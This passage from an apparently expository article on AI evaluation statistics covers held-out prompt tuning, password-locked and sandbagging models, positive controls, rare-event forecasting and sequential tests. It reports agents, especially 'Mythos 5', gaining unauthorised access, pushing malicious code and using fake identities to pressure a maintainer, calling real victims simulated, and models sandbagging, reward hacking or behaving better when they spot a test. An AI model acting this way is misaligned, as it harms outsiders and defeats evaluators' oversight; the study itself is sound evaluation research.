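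Only part of that gap is inflation. The reference value is a weighted average over the shortlist, in which a prompt that scores five points higher gets only 5 percent more weight, so the best prompt may really be better than that average. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the best prompt on some of the questions and scoring it on the rest. This lowered the average result by 0.2 to 1.8 points compared with reporting the highest score, and that drop is probably a better estimate of the inflation. Splitting the questions this way also suits an evaluator who wants to know a model's best performance rather than its average over a shortlist.

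These effects are small because luck matters much less on a large benchmark than in a search with five runs per setup, where the inflation in the example was 30 points.

### Search, freeze, then count

The remedy is to search on one set of tasks, freeze the setup and count fresh runs on another set. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, describes reusing the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. With the proportions it recommends as a starting point, the procedure is:

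1. Explore by hand on two to five tasks.
2. Compare setups on a tuning set of 70 to 80 percent of the tasks, and record every setup tried, including the discarded ones.
3. Write down the chosen prompt, tools, token budget and scoring rule, and the number of runs to count.
4. Run the frozen setup on the remaining 20 to 30 percent of the tasks, which nobody has looked at during tuning, and report only those runs.

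In the example with twenty equal setups, the counted runs would average 10 percent whichever setup the evaluator had picked. If the evaluator changes the prompt after seeing the final results, those results become tuning data, and the evaluator has to start the count again on new tasks.

The recommended proportions work less well for small test suites. With ten hand-built hacking tasks, the final set would have only two or three. A model that fails all three could still succeed on up to 63 percent of tasks of that kind. The evaluator could instead tune on public tasks of the same kind and keep all ten hand-built ones for the final test.

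If there is only one task, such as Zero Energy, the evaluator can still freeze the setup and count fresh runs. This removes the inflation from luck, but the search may have put part of the solution into the prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) consider a prompt reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the capability. A prompt can ask a model to imitate a professional translator, for example, but can't include a French-English dictionary. By the same test, a prompt for attacking a simulated network could include general advice about keeping notes, but not a hint about which server to attack first.

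### Models that hide a capability

Even a careful search can miss a capability that the model doesn't show. To find out when elicitation works, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide known abilities. These password-locked models perform well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

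The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and tested them on coding, maths, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions. On tasks that called for long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so the training must mostly have brought out an ability already there. Demonstrations from one subject also often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

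Recovery was incomplete or failed in several cases:

- **Poor demonstrations.** Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, gave better results than that model's own but often left them far below the hidden level, however many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
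- **Demonstrations the model can't imitate.** On code criticism, even good reference answers left a large gap.
- **A weak start without demonstrations.** Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, often recovered the capability if the locked model already succeeded sometimes. It did poorly on maths, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one and rarely found a correct answer.

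The last failure matters most for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators may have no expert demonstrations to train on. One of the reinforcement methods sampled 32,000 answers over 50 rounds. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would have a 3 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in that many samples, so training would usually have nothing to reward.

Later work has made the hiding more robust. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a "circuit-broken" model, trained so that a missing password changes its internal activity as well as its answers. Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply for it, recovered part of the hidden capability without demonstrations or training. The method then compares internal activity with and without the prefilled words to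 look for the components that suppress the capability.

An evaluator who can train the model should include some runs with a fine-tuned version before claiming that a capability is absent. Fine-tuning creates a different version of the model, but anyone who steals or downloads the weights can fine-tune them too.

### Testing the procedure on a positive control

A clean result means little unless the procedure would have found the capability in a model that has it. To check this, an evaluator can run the same procedure on a positive control. The share of attempts that succeed against the control is an estimate of *q*₁, the chance that the procedure gets a success from a dangerous model. The corresponding chance for an acceptable model is *q*₀. Kaur combines the two into a measure called per-trial discrimination:

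κ = |log₂[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]|

The result is in bits, and each bit from a clean trial halves the odds that the model is dangerous. The red-team campaign described earlier, with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, provides 3.17 bits, which divides the odds by nine. If *q*₀ is 0.85, it provides only 0.58 bits, and if both rates are 0.9, it provides none. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build reference models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on those models.

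The control needs enough trials to estimate *q*₁ well. If a campaign succeeds against the control in 9 of 10 attempts, the lower bound on *q*₁ is 61 percent. With *q*₁ at that bound and *q*₀ still at 0.1, a clean campaign lowers the odds of danger by a factor of 2.3, compared with nine if *q*₁ is 90 percent. With 90 successes in 100 attempts, the lower bound is 84 percent and the factor is 5.5. Several controls are better than many attempts on one, because repeated attempts on one control share whatever makes that model easy or hard to elicit.

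The control should also resemble the model under test. A much stronger model may succeed with almost any prompt, so its success may show only that the tools and scoring work. That is still worth checking. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, for example because of compressed weights or a configuration error, and recommends comparing early results with published scores.

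A password-locked copy of the tested model is a harder check, because the procedure has to bring out a capability the copy doesn't normally show. But success on such a copy may still overstate *q*₁. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that naturally hidden capabilities may be less accessible than the ones they hid. In a small-scale experiment, unlocking models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that learned to hide it afterwards.

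### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also recognise a test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kaur points out that a control that always tries its best would then give too high an estimate of *q*₁. A clean result would therefore be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

More trials can't fix this if the model underperforms in all of them. Suppose a capable model has a probability *s* of underperforming throughout the test, and otherwise succeeds with probability *p* on each trial. Its chance of producing a clean result in *n* trials is

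*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

Extra trials shrink only the second term. The table compares a model that can't do the task at all with one that succeeds 1 percent of the time when it tries.

| Chance that the capable model underperforms | Reduction in the odds of capability after 299 clean trials | Limit with unlimited clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20-fold | none |
| 5% | 10-fold | 20-fold |
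| 20% | 4.2-fold | 5-fold |
| 50% | 1.9-fold | 2-fold |

Evaluators will rarely have a good estimate of *s*, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For example, if a decision requires a tenfold reduction in the odds, 299 clean trials are enough only if *s* is at most about 5 percent.

Possible underperformance doesn't weaken the evidence from a genuine success, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks by trying less hard. It does give evaluators another reason to use fine-tuning. If *s* is 20 percent, the first 299 clean trials reduce the odds 4.2-fold, and adding 2,700 more would only raise that to 5-fold. If fine-tuning cut *s* to 5 percent, 299 clean trials would reduce the odds tenfold. Fine-tuning often brought out the hidden abilities of password-locked models even without the password, but Greenblatt and colleagues didn't test models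 trained to resist it. Their results may therefore be too optimistic for a model whose developer wants to hide something.

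## Measuring how often a model misbehaves

Elicitation suits a test of capability but would distort a measurement of propensity. If someone tunes a prompt until the model does something harmful, the result shows that the behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs, because ordinary users won't send that prompt. To measure propensity, the evaluator has to decide which situations to include and how much weight to give each one.

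Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 20 percent of runs when its task is nearly impossible and it has open internet access, and in 0.01 percent of all other runs. The measured rate is about 10 percent if half the test runs meet both conditions, and about 0.03 percent if one in a thousand does. More trials would not bring these figures closer together, because each is correct for its own mix of situations.

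The measured rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found those three, a fourth that Anthropic had since discovered, and nothing else as severe. That is a rate of one in 120 million, but only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by one partner, which told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection when it actually had one, so neither rate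 is a good estimate of how often Claude would do this in that situation.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's own tests produced a more serious case in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

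One such run is enough to show that the behaviour occurs. Estimating how often it occurs is harder, even for these two networks. The overall rate of 8 percent depends on which models AISI happened to run most.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Rate | 95% range if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10 to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1 to 15% |
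| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |

The count for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The five other models averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a misbehavior rate of up to 28 percent.

The runs were not independent, so these ranges are too narrow. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them, so their runs did not start fresh. AISI catalogued 19 separate acts, but most came from one sustained line of activity, so counting acts instead of runs would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

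The situation was also unusual, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. The prompt doesn't explain all the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. But a rate from two hard hacking exercises is weak evidence about other kinds of work, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

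### From a thousand trials to a million uses

Even if a test perfectly represents real use, 1,000 trials without a bad act are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3 percent, by the rule of three at 95 percent confidence. At that upper limit, a million uses would produce about 3,000 bad acts.

| Trials with no bad acts | Upper bound on the rate | Expected acts in a million uses, at most | In a billion uses, at most |
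|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | 1,000 |

If the expected number of acts is one, the chance of at least one is still 63 percent. If a single act would be a disaster, the evaluator might want a 95 percent chance of none in a million uses. The rate would then have to be below about one in 20 million, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 58 million trials without such an act. No agent test could run anywhere near that many trials if each cost as much as the runs on Zero Energy.

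### Sampling situations from real use

A chatbot developer can get many realistic test situations by reusing old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

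Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured in real use. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where a comparison was possible, it predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. Those prompts had caused problems before, so they are good for finding failures but don't represent ordinary use.

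The method did not clearly beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rates had really changed, and was more accurate on 8 of them.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the live product, especially in how tools behaved. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

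The main forecasts covered single replies in ordinary ChatGPT use and left out business accounts and the coding agent Codex. They provide little evidence about an agent that works alone for hours, as Mythos 5 did.

### Forecasting the worst query

Direct counting records only whether each output was bad. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and one that never does will usually both count as clean. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that one output sampled from it shows the behaviour. They then forecast how high this probability will be for the worst of many more queries:

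1. Draw a set of test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each. For a specific harmful sentence, the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens give the answer without any sampling.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, record *S*, the share of test queries that score at least as high. The highest of 1,000 has *S* = 1/1,000, the second highest 2/1,000, and so on.
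5. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to those ten points.
6. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the largest values in a big sample follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this for elicitation probabilities, but it is still an assumption for queries nobody has tested.

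The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. For example, if the top 1 percent of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1 percent at least one in 10,000, then −log *p* in base 10 falls from 6 to 4, which is a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

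A developer may care more about the chance of at least one bad output across all *n* queries, which is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and estimate it by drawing the *p* values from the test data and the fitted tail. This risk can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for aggregate risk. They then compared the results with those of a simpler method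 that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
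| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but many of the true probabilities were so tiny that a large relative error hardly mattered. The average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when misuse forecasts were extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve, so they tend to err on the side of caution.

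Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. When Jones and colleagues counted any answer containing the key fact, they had to sample at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, a million in all, and the average error was only 0.17. Sampling that much is practical for short answers. An agent task would need perhaps 100 full runs in each of hundreds of situations, so the method is impractical for agent tasks for now.

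The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, and they note that attackers may adapt. The assumption can also fail without a human attacker, as in AISI's incident, where agents left behind accounts and instructions that changed the situation for later agents. The fitted line rests on ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it, yet the method gives no uncertainty range for the forecast.

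### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Like milestone estimates, splitting methods estimate a tiny probability by multiplying larger ones, but their steps are levels of severity instead of parts of a task. This avoids the problem of alternative routes, since a response can reach a level in any way.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses a method called RareTrap to measure how often a random prompt makes a model produce an extremely long or repetitive answer. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It then makes small changes to those prompts, rejecting any new prompt whose answer is shorter than the shortest of those 100, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Each round raises the minimum length to one that only a tenth of the previous set had reached.

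For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 335 of the 1,000 answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. It took 3,700 model calls. Direct counting with the same number of calls would have produced about one such answer on average.

Other estimates took between 200 and 3,700 calls. In four configurations, the researchers ran RareTrap five times and also counted directly. RareTrap's average fell inside the 95 percent range from the direct count in all four. They claim accuracy only for probabilities in the range those checks covered.

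RareTrap also shows that a measured rate can depend heavily on where the prompts come from. It builds prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For one Nemotron model, the chance of an overlong answer was 54.5 percent with one source of prompts and 0.9 percent with another. The paper therefore treats its figures as a common basis for comparing models rather than as forecasts for real use.

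Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a related method that favours rare outputs and then corrects for that preference. Their program repeatedly cuts a story off at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It is more likely to keep endings that are unusually hard to read, and it weights each story to cancel this bias. They tested the method on a tiny model trained on children's stories. With about the same number of tokens, it reached outputs orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling of 4.2 million stories could. Some estimates for the rarest outputs still changed a lot when they doubled the length of the runs, so they trust those only to the nearest power of ten.

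#### Which errors to penalise

Methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs can give answers that are too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on very small models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu could check the estimates because earlier researchers had run 4.3 billion random inputs through the models for each type of text. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the output often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method consistently overestimated the probabilities. The paper's splitting method was closest to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from one output to the next.

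The best method depended on how the estimates were scored. Many standard scores break down when an estimate is zero, so Parulekar and Liu designed one that stays finite and lets the user set how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Splitting scored best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third when the penalties were equal. The method that overestimated scored best when underestimates were penalised more heavily, with an estimate ten times too low receiving almost five times the penalty of one ten times too high. The heavier penalty seems right to me for a decision about releasing a model, as long as the evaluator chooses it before seeing which method scores best under it.

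None of these experiments measured a harmful act by an agent. A program can score length or reading difficulty, but on an agent task someone would have to judge how close each unfinished run is to the harmful act, as with weighted ensemble sampling.

### Replaying the incident

After its incident, AISI instead restarted the model from the moment just before its worst act. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, first published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had when it was about to submit the malicious code. They added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

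With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. That result is compatible with a true rate from 3 to 31 percent.

These are conditional rates, like the later factors in a splitting estimate. They describe what Mythos 5 does once it has planned an attack, and most runs may never get that far. If 5 percent of runs reached that point and the model always went ahead, the overall rate would be 5 percent. The replays are much better for finding out what changes the behaviour, because only the added information differs between them.

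They also show that asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for observing it. When questioned separately, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would do harm once the summary contained about four additions, yet its attack rate did not fall. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question, and for some models the gap was unclear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. This is a reason to be careful with Jones and colleagues' forecasts of misaligned choices, which rest on multiple-choice answers.

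Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models on 100 varied, simulated hacking scenarios, which they built to cover more situations than the original two networks. Other models made the same kind of attack in a range of these scenarios.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and its written reasoning sometimes says that it has. If a share *t* of trials look like tests to the model, the measured rate is

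*t* × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *t*) × (rate when it doesn't)

More trials can make an evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises the test in 80 percent of trials. The measured rate will settle at 0.2 percent. After 1,000 trials, the evaluator will have seen about two bad acts, and the 95 percent range will be wide. After 100,000 trials, the range will be about 0.17 to 0.23 percent, which excludes the 1 percent rate that matters if the model recognises real use as real.

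Dropping the trials in which the model mentions a test would solve the problem only if the model mentioned a test whenever it detected one. The remaining trials may also be a biased sample, since the scenarios that look least like tests may offer the least temptation to misbehave.

Suspecting a test can bias a model's behaviour in either direction. In AISI's replays, models that suspected a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) generally held back. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but it also raised this suspicion more often than earlier Claude models, so its better record may be partly a reaction to the test. Mythos 5 often argued that the people it was attacking were simulated, and used this to justify continuing. It argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants,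 although human programmers use such files too. A model that reasons this way could misbehave more in a simulation than in real use. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often to trust the results.

Bad acts should count even if the model thought nobody real was involved. In the original incident, Mythos 5 also described its targets as part of the exercise, though they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that some models say they are in a simulation even in ordinary use, and advise evaluators to treat bad acts in simulations as important evidence of misalignment.

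An evaluator can therefore use a test that models sometimes recognise, as long as it seems artificial about as often as real use does, and in the same kinds of situation. The mix in the formula is then the same for both. Williams and colleagues came close to this by replaying conversations, which models took for tests about as often as they did real traffic, and far less often than traditional tests. For long agent tasks, the simulated files, websites and people also have to be convincing, and AISI is still working to make its simulations more realistic.

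## Stopping a test early without inflating its errors

The bounds in earlier sections assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. But evaluators see results as they come in. When a run costs over $100 and takes most of a day, they have good reason to stop once the answer looks clear, or to add a few runs if it doesn't. Doing either changes the error rates of an ordinary test.

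### What repeated checking does to an ordinary test

A test designed to have a 5 percent false-alarm rate will exceed it if the results are checked after every trial, because each check is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated a process with a true success rate of 50 percent, tested after each trial whether the rate differed from 50 percent, and stopped at the first significant result. The false-alarm rate was 17 percent by 50 trials, 23 percent by 100 and 26 percent by 150. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm is certain if there is no limit on the number of trials.

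Repeated checking can also lead an evaluator to clear a dangerous model. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 10 percent, and the evaluator stops as soon as the upper bound falls below 10 percent. This happens after 29 trials with no successes, 46 with one, 61 with two or 76 with three. Each test alone would wrongly clear the model at most 5 percent of the time. An evaluator who accepts whichever comes first will clear it 7 percent of the time by trial 46 and 10 percent of the time by trial 76.

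Medical researchers solved part of this problem by planning their checks. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's calculation that ten checks raise a 5 percent false-alarm rate to nearly 20 percent. Requiring significance at the 1.07 percent level at each check brings the overall rate back to 5 percent. An evaluator running 100 trials could apply this rule by checking the results after every ten. Later "alpha-spending" methods divide the allowed error among the checks more flexibly.

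A planned set of checks doesn't cover extra trials that someone adds because the result was close. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which deals with robot tests of perhaps 10 or 50 trials, warns that extending a fixed test this way risks inadvertent p-hacking, a search for significance that invalidates the result.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that allows a decision after any trial. The evaluator first chooses two success rates to tell apart, say a harmless rate of 1 percent and a dangerous rate of 10 percent, and an acceptable chance of each error, say 5 percent. The test then keeps a running score, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two rates:

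- A failure adds ln(0.90/0.99), which is −0.095.
- A success adds ln(0.10/0.01), which is 2.303.
- The test stops when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), which is 2.944, or −2.944.

The evaluator declares the model dangerous at the upper limit, where the results are 19 times as probable under the dangerous rate as under the harmless one, and clears it at the lower limit, where the ratio is reversed. Thirty-one trials without a success are enough to clear a model, and two successes with at most 17 failures are enough to declare it dangerous.

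| Successes so far | Ordinary bound clears the model at trial | Wald's test clears it at trial | Wald's test declares danger if the latest success came by trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 31 | n/a |
| 1 | 46 | 57 | never |
| 2 | 61 | 82 | 19 |
| 3 | 76 | 107 | 44 |

As the middle columns show, allowing for repeated checks increases the number of trials required. The test needs only two more clean trials than the ordinary bound if there are no successes, but many more after a success. Its total chance of clearing a model with a 10 percent success rate is 5.0 percent, however many times the evaluator checks.

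*AgentAssay* (2026) describes the same test for AI agents and states that each error rate stays within its target, but Wald's simple limits guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than the sum of their targets. In this example, the false-alarm rate is about 2.3 percent, well below its target, because a success moves the score so far that it usually overshoots the upper limit.

Wald's approximate formula gives an average of 37 trials when the true rate is 1 percent. An exact calculation, which includes the overshoot, gives about 40. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 61 trials, and three or more successes lead to a verdict of danger. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer trials on average at either of the two chosen rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar reduction for testing claims that a dangerous capability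 is absent, with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the claim is true.

The number of trials saved by stopping early depends on the model's true rate. Testing a model at 10 percent takes about 24 trials on average. Testing a model at 4 percent takes about 50 on average, leads to either verdict with nearly equal probability, and takes more than 100 about one time in ten. An evaluator can set a maximum number of trials in advance and call any unfinished test inconclusive, which doesn't raise either error rate.

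One success offsets 24 failures, so wrongly scoring two failures as successes in the first 19 trials would be enough to classify a model as capable when it can't do the task.

### Testing by betting

Wald's test commits the evaluator to two stopping limits, but a newer family of methods lets the evaluator stop for any reason, such as running out of budget or a colleague asking about the results. These methods are easiest to understand as a gambling game.

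Suppose an evaluator wants to disprove the claim that a model succeeds at least 10 percent of the time. The evaluator starts with $1 and before each trial bets that the model will fail. A failure multiplies the money by 1.1 and a success multiplies it by 0.1. These multipliers are the same likelihood ratios as in Wald's test. If the true rate is exactly 10 percent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, the evaluator loses money on average. A large profit is therefore evidence against the claim.

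Ville's inequality quantifies that evidence. If a gambler starts a fair game with $1 and never goes into debt, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reached $20 more often than that and quit each time, they would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An evaluator who rejects the claim on reaching $20 will therefore reject a true claim at most 5 percent of the time over the whole test.

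Statisticians call the running total an e-process if its average is at most 1 when the claim is true, whatever rule the gambler uses to stop. The evaluator can change the bet from trial to trial, but must set each bet before seeing that trial's result and must count every trial. If the money for testing runs out when the total is $8, the test still provides some evidence, and a later batch on the same version can continue from $8.

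To get a range of plausible success rates, the evaluator plays a separate game against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose game has not reached $20. Updating the range after each trial produces a confidence sequence. There is a 95 percent probability that every range in the sequence contains the true rate, so the evaluator can stop after any trial.

Zhou and colleagues apply this to audits in which the auditor chooses each test case after seeing the earlier results. They added a weakness in chemistry questions to a simulated AI system. An auditor who knew exactly where the weakness was could show it with about 15 to 25 observations. Passing a system took longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a system before the auditor has spent the planned search budget, because the auditor might still find a weakness. Auditors using weaker search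 strategies often passed the faulty system, so a valid stopping rule doesn't make up for a poor search.

### What the freedom to stop costs

The number of trials needed depends on how well the evaluator can choose the bets in advance. The table shows how many trials without a success it takes to reach $20 against each of two claims.

| Rate to rule out | All the money on failure | Bet designed for a rate one tenth as high | Bets spread evenly over all rates |
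|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 69 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 984 |

The first column matches the fixed-sample bounds exactly. An ordinary clean-run test is equivalent to betting everything on failure in every trial, so a single success leaves the evaluator with nothing. The bet in the next column needs about a tenth more trials but leaves the evaluator money to continue after a success. Spreading the bets gives a range for any success rate but takes two to three times as many clean trials.

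The extra width is smaller when successes are common. After 30 successes in 100 trials, the spread bets give a range of 17 to 46 percent, compared with 21 to 40 percent for the Clopper-Pearson interval. For a threshold decision, an evaluator who has already named the relevant rates should use them to set the bets.

Asking for more guarantees also widens the range. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares a single confidence sequence for an average over several areas with one built by combining a separate sequence for each area. With *J* equally important areas and the same total number of trials, the combined range is at least √*J* times as wide. For nine areas, it is at least three times as wide, and matching the single sequence would take at least nine times as many trials. Separate sequences are worth the extra trials only if someone will act on the results for individual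 areas or may later change how the areas are weighted.

### Savings on language-model tests

*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to measure a model's score on a large, fixed pool of questions. A smaller model predicts how the tested model will do on each question. The method labels the answers whose predictions seem least certain, corrects for this uneven selection, and stops once the 95 percent range is 5 percentage points wide. On three benchmarks, it needed 54 to 62 percent fewer labels than a standard e-process with random selection. On MMLU, it needed 3,242 labels instead of 8,144.

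That saving is relative to another method that allows stopping at any time. A random sample of a size fixed in advance would need at most about 1,540 labels for a range of the same width. The method also assumes that the tested model and its score on each question stay fixed. Its selection rules use the model's answers to every question in the pool, so it reduces grading but not the number of model runs. This helps when experts have to grade the answers, but much less in a hacking test, where a program can often check the result and the runs are expensive.

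The paper also shows how an earlier adaptive method without this protection, Cer-Eval, can go wrong. Cer-Eval used the same results to group the questions and to calculate its range. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, the range missed the true score 16.1 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

Choosing informative questions doesn't always help. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) used older models' results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new one. No selection rule was best in all of the paper's synthetic tests, and picking questions at random was often competitive. The ranges narrowed more slowly when the new model differed more from the old ones. This is a serious limitation for dangerous-capability tests, because evaluators most need to measure new models that differ sharply from their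 predecessors.

Testers can use a related method to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will show a failure unlike any seen before. On real coding-agent sessions, getting this bound below 10 percent took an average of 3,045 fully labelled sessions. Using a cheap automatic labeller for most of the labelling cut the full labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. As with CELEUS, whether this saves money depends on how much labels cost relative to runs.

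### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

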